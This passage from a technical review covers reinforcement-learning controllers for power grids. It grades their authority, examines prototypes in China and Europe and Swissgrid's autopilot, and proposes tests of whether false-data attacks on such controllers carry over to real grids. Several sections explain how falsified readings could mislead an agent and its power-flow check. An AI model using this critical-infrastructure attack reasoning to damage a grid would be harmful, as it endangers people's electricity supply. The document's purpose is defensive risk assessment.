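Several grid operators have tried learned controllers on their own data, and at least one installed a prototype in a control centre. Most of these controllers advise a human operator or run on recorded data, and the published accounts do not clearly show any of them sending commands to a transmission grid. The Swiss operator Swissgrid lets a program it calls AI act on its own, but it doesn't mention reinforcement learning in its account of the program.

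A controller's authority largely determines whether anything can block a harmful action, the fourth link between an attacker's access and an outage. If a controller's decisions only go into a log file, an attacker who changes them achieves nothing. The cases fall into five grades, from least authority to most:

1. **Simulation on operator data.** The controller acts on a utility's own grid model or recorded snapshots.
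2. **Shadow mode.** It receives live data and computes actions, but nobody carries them out.
3. **Advice.** It suggests actions to a person, who decides.
4. **Closed loop with a safety check.** Its commands go to equipment automatically after another program has tested them.
5. **Closed loop without a safety check.** Its commands go straight to equipment.

### The prototype in Jiangsu

The best documented case grew out of Grid Mind, a project sponsored by the State Grid Corporation of China at the research institute GEIRI North America. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent designed as an adviser. When a voltage leaves its limits, the agent suggests new voltage settings for the generators and predicts the result. A human operator verifies the suggestion before anyone carries it out. The paper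 reports tests only on the IEEE 14-bus network. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019) sets out a plan to increase the agent's authority, from an operator's assistant in the medium term to the core of a grid-operating "ROBOT" in the long term.

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype agent that its developers installed in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company in November 2019. It exchanged data with the energy management system (EMS) every five minutes. The developers trained it with soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm behind one of the battery agents that Broda-Milian and colleagues attacked. For each snapshot of the grid, the agent chose voltage settings for 12 generators at five power stations serving the city of Zhangjiagang. It had to keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 per-unit,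 keep lines within their limits and cut transmission losses by at least 0.5 percent.

The published results cover 7,249 snapshots from 3 December 2019 to 13 January 2020. In 1,019 of them, at least one voltage was outside its limits. The agent's settings fully corrected 1,014 of these and improved the other five. Transmission losses fell by an average of 3.6 percent.

It is unclear whether these settings ever reached the generators. Diao and colleagues write in one passage that the agent adjusts the settings every five minutes, but elsewhere they call the results numerical simulations. They also mention a pilot project "underway" to apply learned voltage control in a closed loop, by switching capacitors and reactors in a small zone. That would be an odd next step if the prototype already controlled generators. Voltage violations appear in 14 percent of the snapshots, which would be surprising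 if the agent had been correcting nearly all of them on the real grid. Shadow mode is therefore the most likely grade, although operators may have used some of the output as advice.

The data also leave some doubt about how well the agent performed. The snapshots cover only 60 percent of the 12,096 five-minute intervals in those six weeks. Diao and colleagues trained on snapshots for which the power flow had a solution. If the missing snapshots were excluded because they had no solution, they may include the ones with the worst data.

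They also made two extra copies of the snapshots, shuffled them, and used 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. If they pooled all three copies, about 96 percent of the test snapshots also appeared in the training set, so very little in the test was new to the agent. The paper presents the 1,014 corrections as results of real-time use, so they may come from a separate run in which the agent saw each snapshot for the first time. The paper does not explain how those results relate to the shuffled test.

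The developers retrained the agent twice a week on new EMS data. Someone who falsified measurements for long enough could therefore change the agent's policy as well as its immediate decisions. The simulated observation attacks usually begin after training, so they don't measure this risk.

### Later work in East China

*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a similar prototype in a provincial control centre in East China. The prototype also reads live EMS snapshots every five minutes. The researchers trained a voltage agent on about 6,000 snapshots and tested it on roughly 3,000 more. It corrected every voltage violation within two rounds of commands. When they added lower transmission losses as a goal, the agent reduced losses by about 1 percent.

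Another agent had to keep five important transmission corridors below 90 percent of their limits by changing the output of 150 generators. The researchers used 51,891 snapshots from January to July 2020, a third of them for testing. The agent succeeded within three rounds of commands. The data were more than four years old when the paper appeared in January 2025.

In this design, a power flow calculation tests the agent's action against the current state of the grid before the action takes effect. The researchers tested the agent's actions on top of the control centre's conventional automatic voltage control system, which already ran around the clock. This comes close to a closed loop with a safety check. However, the researchers verified the results with the control centre's grid software and do not report measured voltages from before and after a command, so the case studies in the control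 centre don't establish that the agent controlled any equipment.

They also suggest that a trained agent could work directly from SCADA data or faster sensors, without an accurate real-time model of the grid. This would speed up its response, but it could also remove state estimation and the bad-data detection that comes with it, leaving one less obstacle for an attacker who falsifies a substation's measurements.

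In *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained agents on planning models from State Grid's Zhejiang company. In the roughly 225-bus zone around the city of Jinhua, one agent cleared all overloads by adjusting seven generators. In a second case, adjusting generators was not enough, and another agent had to shift demand between substations. The agents were penalised for overloads that would follow the loss of a line, so they were trained for N-1 security, which the Grid2Op benchmark does not require by default. The agents' output was a corrected planning file for engineers. Like Shi and colleagues' tests on the New England model, this was simulation on operator data.

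### Assistants for European operators

European work has concentrated on tools that advise operators on network topology. Britain's system operator, NESO, interviewed nine transmission operators and six software vendors for *Network Topology Optimisation*. It found topology tools in use at 13 operators, but only "a handful" had begun to use machine learning. The tools are not integrated with the EMS or SCADA. Support staff typically run the simulations and then advise the control room, so a person has to turn any recommendation into a command. NESO also lists vulnerability to data perturbations among the general weaknesses of machine learning for this task.

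The Dutch operator TenneT uses a tool named GridOptions. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version for part of the Dutch 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations. The evening before each day of operation, the tool calculates flows for every relevant layout, discards the unsafe layouts and searches for good sequences of the rest through the day. It then tests 20 to 30 of these sequences with a full alternating-current power flow, including the loss of single elements, and shows them to operators, who choose among them.

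GridOptions searches for the best options with conventional optimisation, so it has no trained policy for an attacker to mislead. The open-source foundation LF Energy (2026) refers to TenneT's "ML-driven topology optimisation", which could suggest otherwise, though the phrase may refer to a different tool. GridOptions is also hard to attack through live measurements because it works from forecasts. An attacker would have to falsify the forecasts or the grid model the evening before, and operators would still have several hours to notice.

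Reinforcement learning is central to AI4REALNET, a European research project whose partners include TenneT and the French operator RTE. Its power-grid assistant, AINETUS, connects learned agents to a screen on which operators can accept suggestions. In February 2026, *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) listed Grid2Op as the environment for these agents. The partners planned to combine the components in April on a virtual machine at RTE. *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* (Jones, 2026) reported that the software was available as open source by June. Neither the release nor the planned work at RTE shows that the assistant is used in a control room.

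AI4REALNET also tests its agents against attacks. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official progress report to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, along with programs that simulate cyberattacks and failures. The possible roles it describes range from full human control to full AI control. The assistant the project has built falls between the two, and a human makes the decisions.

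Other projects give reinforcement learning the same role. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) demonstrates this on a simulated grid, where an agent proposes switching actions with an N-1 check and an operator makes the final decision. In Germany, *InnOpTEM* is developing reinforcement learning and three other approaches to congestion, mainly for decision support. A talk at LF Energy's European summit in September 2026 presented reinforcement learning as a control-room aid for the moments after an outage.

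All of these systems, in China and in Europe, are for transmission grids. Much of the attack evidence concerns volt-var controllers on local feeders, where equipment often operates without control-room involvement. Human approval of switching actions on a transmission grid does not protect a learned controller inside a solar inverter.

### Swissgrid's autopilot and other kinds of AI

Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot has the most authority of any system here. It predicts the gap between generation and demand, selects the cheapest offers of balancing energy and activates them automatically. Swissgrid put it into regular operation between January and May 2025, according to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*. Operators no longer approve each activation, but they regularly check the results.

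Steiner describes what the program does, but not how Swissgrid trained it. It may not use reinforcement learning, since a combination of prediction and optimisation could also forecast imbalances and choose the cheapest offer. Such a program would still be vulnerable to false data. If a falsified reading made it predict a 200 MW shortage that didn't exist, it might activate energy that pushed the real system out of balance. But we couldn't tell from the published attacks on learned policies how small a falsification would be enough.

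Some AI tools in control rooms don't make decisions. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, offers a program that answers operators' questions about alarms (EPRI, 2026). The French company La Javaness is developing a dispatching assistant that imitates operators' past decisions, according to its *The Evolution of Grid Operations*. This assistant does learn a policy, but from those decisions rather than from rewards.

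Automatic control also long predates learned controllers. Conventional voltage control systems in France, Italy and China already adjust equipment across whole regions within minutes, and they are already exposed to false data. Handing this task to a learned controller could increase the damage such data does. In Chen and colleagues' voltage tests, the same false data did several times as much damage to learned agents as to a conventional controller.

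| System | Method | Data or network | Highest documented authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Mind (2019) | Reinforcement learning | IEEE 14-bus and a 200-bus network | Test-network simulation; designed to advise |
| Jiangsu prototype (2019–2020) | Reinforcement learning | Live EMS snapshots | Probably shadow mode |
| East China prototype (2025) | Reinforcement learning | Live EMS snapshots | Shadow mode; designed for a closed loop with a power flow check |
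| Zhejiang planning agents (2021) | Reinforcement learning | Operator's planning models | Simulation on operator data |
| AINETUS (2026) | Reinforcement learning | Grid2Op | Test-network simulation; designed to advise |
| GridOptions, TenneT | Optimisation | Operator's forecasts and grid model | Advice, the evening before |
| Optimizer Autopilot, Swissgrid (2025) | Forecasting and cost optimisation; training method not stated | Live operation | Closed loop; no safety check described |

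### Batteries, buildings and data centres

The owner of a battery, a building or a data centre's cooling system can give a learned controller full authority over it without involving a grid operator. The controller cannot open a transmission line or change a generator's voltage, so it affects the grid only through the power its site consumes or supplies.

Suppose, for example, that a data centre draws 100 MW, 20 MW of it for cooling, and that false readings make a learned controller switch all the cooling off and on. Demand then changes by 20 MW. By Huang and colleagues' figures, 1 percent of Texas's demand is about 700 MW, so an attacker would need to mislead the controllers at 35 such data centres at once to change demand by that much. Even then, the change would be well within Texas's reserves. The attack threatens the data centre's owner, whose computers would overheat, much more than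 it threatens the grid.

The attack could be more serious if thousands of sites share a supplier, run the same policy and download the same weather forecast, because one falsified forecast could make them all respond the same way at once. For these controllers, the number of identical copies therefore matters more to the grid than how much authority each one has.

### What a person or a power flow check would stop

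*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes how an operator would use an assistant like AI4REALNET's. The agent recommends an action and shows the action's predicted effect and the agent's confidence. The operator can accept the recommendation, ask for an explanation or look for an alternative with a separate power flow tool.

Operators sometimes reject technically sound suggestions. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed layouts to an operator, asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" and turned the answers into rules for future tools. An operator would probably reject a bizarre switching action produced by an attack, but might accept a slightly worse version of a routine action because there would be no reason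 to question it.

A power flow check can catch harmful actions that look normal, but only if it uses correct data. Suppose the true voltage at a bus is 1.06 per-unit and the upper limit is 1.07, as in the Jiangsu tests. An attacker makes the voltage appear to be 1.02, and the agent proposes raising it by 0.02 to reduce losses. If the check uses the same false reading, it predicts 1.04 and approves the action, and the real voltage rises to 1.08. A check that uses the true state predicts 1.08 and blocks the action. The false reading is less than 4 percent below the true one, which is within the bound Chen and colleagues used.

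Like an operator's review, a check that reads the EMS directly therefore helps against changes made between the EMS and the agent, but not against falsified substation measurements that have passed bad-data detection. The same false data can mislead both the check and the operator, so multiplying their failure rates is risky. If a check missed 10 percent of harmful actions and an operator approved 50 percent, the share getting past both would be 5 percent only if the two failed independently.

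Neither safeguard helps much when the agent fails to suggest a needed action. If false readings hide an overload, the agent may recommend doing nothing, which leaves no command to reject. The operator then has to notice the overload some other way. This failure could be serious if operators rely on the agent for warnings as well as remedies.

Review also takes time. In the Jiangsu data, an operator who reviewed only the voltage corrections would have seen about 24 a day. An agent that also tries to reduce losses could propose a change every five minutes, or 288 a day. At Swissgrid, operators hardly used the first version of the Optimizer, which only gave advice, partly because it took too much time. The company brought in interns to help them use it more, and later removed the approval step. A utility could therefore move from advice to closed-loop control for practical reasons, without any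 new evidence that the program resists false data.

Operators have the least time to check an assistant's recommendation after an outage, which is also when the assistant is most useful. An operator who could verify the recommendation in a few seconds would hardly need the assistant. A power flow check is fast enough, but it tests only the state the grid settles into.

A line-disconnection attack opens the line whatever authority the learned controller has, but that authority determines who responds. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the agent responded by itself at the next step. If the agent only advised operators, they would choose the response, so the agents' survival times in those experiments do not predict how long a grid with human operators would last.

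### What regulators and agencies ask for

The European Union's AI Act treats AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk. Article 15 requires protection against manipulated training data and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which describes an observation attack. Tjhay and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify how to measure robustness. They propose measures such as how often false inputs change an agent's action, how similar the new action is to the original, and how quickly performance recovers.

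*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review explains that a July 2026 amendment moved the start of these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It may be hard to decide which tools count as safety components. A program that prevents overloads seems a clear case, but one that suggests cheaper layouts to an operator is less clear.

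Tjhay and colleagues focus on false inputs partly because they think the systems that carry commands are better protected. Their simulated attackers can change readings by up to 10 percent, a limit they base on Zheng and colleagues' claim that state estimation cannot detect smaller changes. Whether state estimation can detect such changes depends on the number of meters and their accuracy. If a regulator adopted a test with a fixed 10 percent limit, an agent could pass it and still fail against replayed readings.

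In North America, standards from the reliability organisation NERC require N-1 security whether or not a grid uses a learned controller. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. The guidance recommends human oversight and fail-safes, but it is not binding.

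### What a short record without incidents can show

Suppose that nothing went wrong during the six weeks in Jiangsu. If incidents happen at random and at a constant rate, a period without any is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of up to

3 / (length of the period).

Six weeks is 0.115 years, so the true rate could be as high as 26 incidents a year. Ten systems that each ran for a year without an incident would lower the limit to 0.3 incidents per system per year, or roughly one every three years. Even a rate that high would be far too frequent for a controller that could black out a city.

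The calculation also applies only to controllers that could have caused an incident. A prototype in shadow mode could not have caused one, whatever an attacker did to it, so its six weeks are not evidence of safe control. They are also not evidence of resistance to attack if nobody tried to attack it. When a controller only advises operators, the bad recommendations they reject never appear in outage statistics. A log of those rejections, and of accepted recommendations that operators later regretted, would provide more information about the controller than a count of blackouts.

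## What tests would show whether an attack result carries over?

Researchers can test a controller's resistance to attack without waiting for incidents. Five kinds of test fall between a benchmark and a field trial, and each replaces some of the benchmark's simplifications with something closer to a working grid.

| Test | Link of the attack chain it tests | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Second power flow solver | Harm to the grid, in settled states | Anything that happens between settled states |
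| Dynamic simulation with protection | Harm to the grid, including the first seconds | Whether the simulated relay settings match those in the field |
| Operator's network model with state estimation | Whether false data reach the controller | Human review, or errors in the operator's model |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Whether real devices delay or block an action | The response of a full-size grid and its operators |
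| Shadow mode on live data | Whether the controller acts wrongly in real conditions | The effects of its actions |

None of these tests shows whether an attacker could get in. A utility can test that separately by hiring specialists to attempt a break-in.

### Simulators, state estimation and live data

Researchers can first replay the attacked controller's commands from the benchmark in a second solver. If the harm disappears, it depended on the original solver. They can then let the controller and the attacker respond to the new solver's readings, which also tests whether the controller still makes the same mistakes.

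Changing the simulator can greatly affect a controller's performance even without an attacker. He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning*, trained controllers for a virtual power plant, a group of solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and air-conditioning systems that one operator runs together. Their training model had a single bus, so it had no lines to overload. When they moved the controllers to a feeder model in OpenDSS without retraining, the operating cost of an agent trained with PPO rose by 11.9 percent. Another learned controller cost slightly less than its closest rival in the training model but about 2.6 percent more in OpenDSS. A small difference between two controllers under attack could also reverse when the simulator changes.

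Two comparisons of dynamic and power flow models disagree about when in a cascade the models diverge. In *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*, Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2014) found that the models tended to agree on the early stages but differed substantially on the later ones. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2022) reports that, for 1,000 double outages on a 200-bus network, the models agreed in the long term, but failures spread faster at first in the power flow model, which disconnects every overloaded line at each iteration.

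Researchers therefore have to run the dynamic simulation for each attack rather than apply a standard correction to benchmark results. Preferably, they would run it with several models of how customers' demand responds to voltage, since Song and colleagues found that the choice of model strongly affects the risk of a cascade.

To test state estimation, researchers can place an estimator between the simulated grid and the controller and let the attacker change only the raw meter readings. The estimator's model of the network should be imperfect, because real operators' models have slightly wrong impedances and sometimes a wrong breaker position. These errors make correct readings look inconsistent and false ones harder to detect. Researchers should also set the false alarm rate in advance, because a detector sensitive enough to stop almost any attack would raise too many false alarms to be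 useful in a control room.

A utility could run two copies of the controller in shadow mode, where neither copy's actions are carried out. One copy would receive true live readings and the other falsified ones, and the utility would record when their actions differ. This would test the policy under real operating conditions instead of benchmark scenarios. However, each new set of readings would reflect the operators' actions, not those of the attacked copy, so that copy's mistakes could not build on one another. Shadow mode therefore probably underestimates attacks that work over several steps.

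### Microgrid agents on a real-time test bed

Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning*, took learned controllers from a training simulator to a real-time test bed. They used a modified IEEE 123-node network with three connected microgrids, small grids that have their own generation. Each microgrid has a conventional generator and two inverters. One inverter is grid-forming, meaning it sets its own voltage and frequency, and the other follows the network's voltage.

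The attacker shifts the voltage set-points of the grid-forming inverters. Each microgrid has a learned agent that reads the voltages at its two inverters and tries to cancel the shift:

set-point = normal value + attacker's shift + agent's correction.

The agents are the defence. The attack targets the equipment they control and leaves their readings accurate.

The researchers trained the agents on seven attack scenarios and tested them in software on 300. Most of the 300 ended with a high reward, which they take as recovery. They then connected the agents to Hypersim, a real-time simulator that computed the network every 50 microseconds. The training simulator describes each alternating voltage only by its size and angle, so it can miss some of the fast behaviour of inverters.

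On the test bed, the attacker changed the set-points at 20, 70 and 120 seconds. When the attack hit two of the three grid-forming inverters, the agents brought the voltages back within the desired limits. When it hit all three, the agents kept the voltages within bounds. Without the agents, the same attack made the inverters lose stability between 70 and 120 seconds, after the attacker had lowered all the set-points together. The paper presents these results as graphs and does not give a success rate for the test bed or an amount of lost load.

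The transfer is weaker evidence than the phrase "hardware-in-the-loop" suggests, because the network, generators and inverters were all software inside Hypersim. Mukherjee and colleagues also deliberately made the generator and inverter models, and their controls, identical in the two simulators and checked that their responses matched. The test shows that the policies still worked with a more detailed solver and a communication link. A utility would mainly want to know how they would work with a physical inverter that behaves differently from its model, and the test can't show that.

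### Other hardware-side tests

Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, included much more protection. They ran models of the IEEE 14-, 37- and 39-bus networks on a real-time simulator connected by Ethernet to a laptop with a learned agent. The agent can trigger load shedding or reduce generation before the conventional relays would act.

In an example on the 39-bus network, an attacker falsifies the measured flows on lines between areas, so the generators' automatic control acts on false data. Frequency leaves the safe range within a second. Conventional protection disconnects all the generation after 2.5 seconds, whereas the agent disconnects only 15 percent of it, after 1.1 seconds, and frequency returns to the safe range.

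This agent also reads line flows, so some of the false data may have reached it, but none of the study's five kinds of attack was designed to mislead its policy. An agent that can disconnect generators within a fraction of a second would be an attractive target, because an attacker who fed it false readings of rising frequency might cause the outage it is meant to prevent.

In other tests, the attacker manipulates equipment directly:

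- *Admittance-Guided Inverter Dispatch Command Manipulation Attack* (2026) reports a test with controller hardware and a microgrid that had four inverters. False commands to the most vulnerable inverter destabilised the microgrid. False commands to an arbitrary inverter were not enough, even when the attacker had full control of it.
- In *Impact Assessment of Cyberattacks in Inverter-Based Microgrids* (2025), a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, plays the part of a compromised control device. It exchanges data and control signals with a real-time model of the 39-bus network, and in one scenario a circuit breaker switches six times in half a second.

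The four-inverter result shows that an attacker with full control of one inverter can still fail to destabilise a microgrid. A policy that only gives wrong commands may therefore also do little harm, depending on which device it controls and in which direction it errs.

No preprint seems to report a hardware test of an attack designed to mislead a learned grid controller. Such a test may exist in a journal or in a utility's unpublished work. For now, the claim that falsified readings can make such a controller damage a grid rests on software simulation.

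### Measures of robustness and recovery

Better tests also need better measures than total reward. Tjhay and colleagues propose several for agents that manage congestion, the overloading of lines. Besides the changes in an agent's actions, their robustness measures include:

- the loss of reward and the number of steps before the grid fails
- the reward per action, which falls when the agent switches equipment unnecessarily
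- how often a change in each particular reading leads to a different action.

The resilience measures are how long performance falls, how long it takes to recover, the area between the reward curves with and without the disturbance, and how closely the grid returns to the state it would have reached undisturbed.

One study tested a single agent on Grid2Op's IEEE 14-bus network, in 35 runs of up to four weeks. Random faults imitated missing or inaccurate measurements and lasted 30 minutes on average. A tailored attack changed the readings by up to 10 percent at every step, using a method much like that of Chen and colleagues. The third disturbance was a learned attacker that chose when and how to attack.

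| Disturbance | Reward and survival, compared with none | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Steps for the grid's state to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults | Above 90% in most cases | 6 to 34 | 288 to 339 |
| Tailored attack at every step | Above 90% | 1.7 | 452 |
| Learned attacker | Below 30% | 53 | 1,057 |

The tailored attack hardly affected this agent, although a similar attack with a tighter bound cut the reward of Chen and colleagues' topology agent by 79 percent. An attack's effect on one agent therefore does not reliably predict its effect on another, even in the same simulator. The learned attacker did far more harm, and the grid's state took 1,057 steps, or 3.7 days, to recover after its attacks.

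But the learned attacker could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number. A basic plausibility check would probably reject a reading of zero on a busy line, so the attack might do less damage in a test that includes bad-data detection. The published totals do not separate the damage caused by these replacements from the damage caused by changes of 10 percent or less.

The resilience measures can mislead on their own. Performance dropped least often under the learned attacker, at 0.38 times per 1,000 steps, even though that attacker destroyed the grid soonest. Under random faults, the area between the reward curves was 47, 146 and 55 when the chance of a new fault at each step was 20, 40 and 60 percent, respectively. Either 35 runs are too few to measure this area reliably, or it depends too much on a few bad episodes. Anyone who uses these measures should also report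 survival.

### Separating the gaps between simulation and reality

*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find out which simplification is responsible for a result. It studies learned controllers for traffic lights and divides the difference between simulation and reality into four gaps, one for each part of the reinforcement learning problem. An observation gap affects the information the controller receives, an action gap affects what happens to its commands, a transition gap affects how the system responds, and a reward gap is a difference between the training score and what people want.

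The benchmark uses a second simulated environment to stand in for the real world. Al Rafi and colleagues first calibrate it so that a controller performs almost equally well in both environments, then introduce one gap between them at a time. Any further loss in performance is due to that gap. They tested two controllers on ten road networks with 33 versions of the gaps.

Every gap made performance worse, and delayed commands did the most damage. However, larger losses were not always harder to reduce. Methods that predicted the traffic at the moment a delayed command would take effect recovered most of the loss from delays. Failed detectors caused a comparatively small loss, but even the best countermeasure for them often made performance worse.

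The same division would work for an attack on a grid controller:

| Gap | Example in traffic | Example in a grid | Part of the attack result it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Failed or noisy detectors | State estimation, late or missing readings | Whether false data reach the controller |
| Action | Delayed or forbidden signal changes | Slow breakers, interlocks, operator approval | Whether anything blocks the action |
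| Transition | Rain, snow, heavier vehicles | Relays, dynamics, different line limits | Whether the grid suffers harm |
| Reward | Safety or emissions instead of delay | Lost megawatts instead of survival steps | Whether the measure of harm is meaningful |

Breaker timing is one action gap that is easy to miss in a benchmark. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* that an agent has no information about how long real breakers take to open and close, so it could cause a short circuit by switching several in quick succession. Interlocks should prevent many such errors, but a simulator in which every switch finishes within one time step cannot test whether they do.

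An attack study needs one more comparison than the traffic study, because researchers have to test each gap both with and without the attack. Suppose a controller scores 100 without an attack and 40 with one, so the attack lowers its score by 60 points. With a delay on its commands, it scores 50 without the attack and 30 with it. The attack now lowers the score by only 20 points, because the delay had already lowered it. If researchers compared only the attacked scores, the fall from 40 to 30 would make it look as if the delay had made the attack worse.

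Testing on a second simulator may also understate the difference between simulation and a real grid. Zhou and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in simulation, then had it watch a physical screen through a camera. Its performance collapsed, although an agent trained directly on the physical set-up reached about 49 percent of human level. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) gives an example of successful transfer, in which drones learned to race with the help of simulation and then beat human champions.

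Al Rafi and colleagues leave combinations of different gaps to future work. These combinations are essential for power grids, because in the appliance-attack studies, adding generator protection made the damage look worse until the researchers also added load shedding.

### A test protocol

Chen and colleagues' 39-bus voltage experiment would be a good one to repeat. They already compared learned agents with a conventional controller, and other researchers have built dynamic models of this network with protection. A complete test could run as follows:

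1. **Prepare the controllers.** Train ten copies of each learned agent, to show how much the result depends on chance in training. Include the model predictive controller and one that never changes its settings.
2. **Fix the attacker's resources.** Choose which meters the attacker can alter, by how much, and how much computing time is available. Design a separate attack for each controller with the same resources.
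3. **Run the benchmark version.** Use only a power flow, with true readings, random noise and the attack.
4. **Add protection.** Include the relays that respond to line current and voltage.
5. **Add state estimation.** The attacker now changes raw meter readings, and bad-data detection can reject them.
6. **Add dynamics.** Simulate governors, voltage regulators and frequency, along with the relays that respond to frequency.

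At each new stage, researchers should replay the earlier attack to see whether the original result still holds, then let the attacker design a new one to see whether the added layer really protects the grid. They should also test each layer alone on a smaller set of scenarios, since its effect may depend on which other layers are present.

Researchers should measure harm in megawatts disconnected and minutes until customers have power again. A power flow calculation doesn't model disconnections, so for the benchmark version they can count the load at buses where the voltage is low enough to trip a relay. They should list runs without a power flow solution separately. They also need a rule for reconnecting customers, such as a fixed number of megawatts per minute once voltages are stable, because otherwise the benchmark has no way to determine when power returns.

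The researchers should publish the success criterion before the first run. For example, an attack could count as successful if it disconnects 305 MW, or 5 percent of this network's load, for at least 15 minutes. The benchmark result would carry over if the attack succeeds in at least 5 percent of full-simulation scenarios with the learned controller, and significantly more often than with the conventional one. The researchers would need about 280 independent scenarios per controller to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 5 percent and 1 percent. A utility might well choose a stricter threshold.

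Several outcomes would overturn the benchmark result or narrow it:

- **The conventional controller loses as much load.** The danger is then real, but it comes from false data or a weak grid and not from the learned policy.
- **The attack fails once state estimation is in place, even after a redesign.** The benchmark result then applies only to an attacker who can change data after the estimator, inside the control room's network.
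- **The controller still makes the wrong decisions, but customers keep their power.** The policy is sensitive to false readings, but the claim that this would cause an outage fails for this network.
- **The full simulation shows much more harm than the benchmark.** The benchmark was then wrong in the other direction, and a controller that passed it could still be unsafe.

If no attack succeeds in 280 scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent (3/280). The scenarios should therefore include many hours of heavy demand and recent outages, when a single successful attack would do the most damage.

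For an attack that opens lines, researchers could use Pan and colleagues' adversary, with the rule-based controller from *Managing power grids through topology actions* as the conventional controller. To test state estimation, they would check whether the estimator recognises the new layout quickly enough for the controller to respond.
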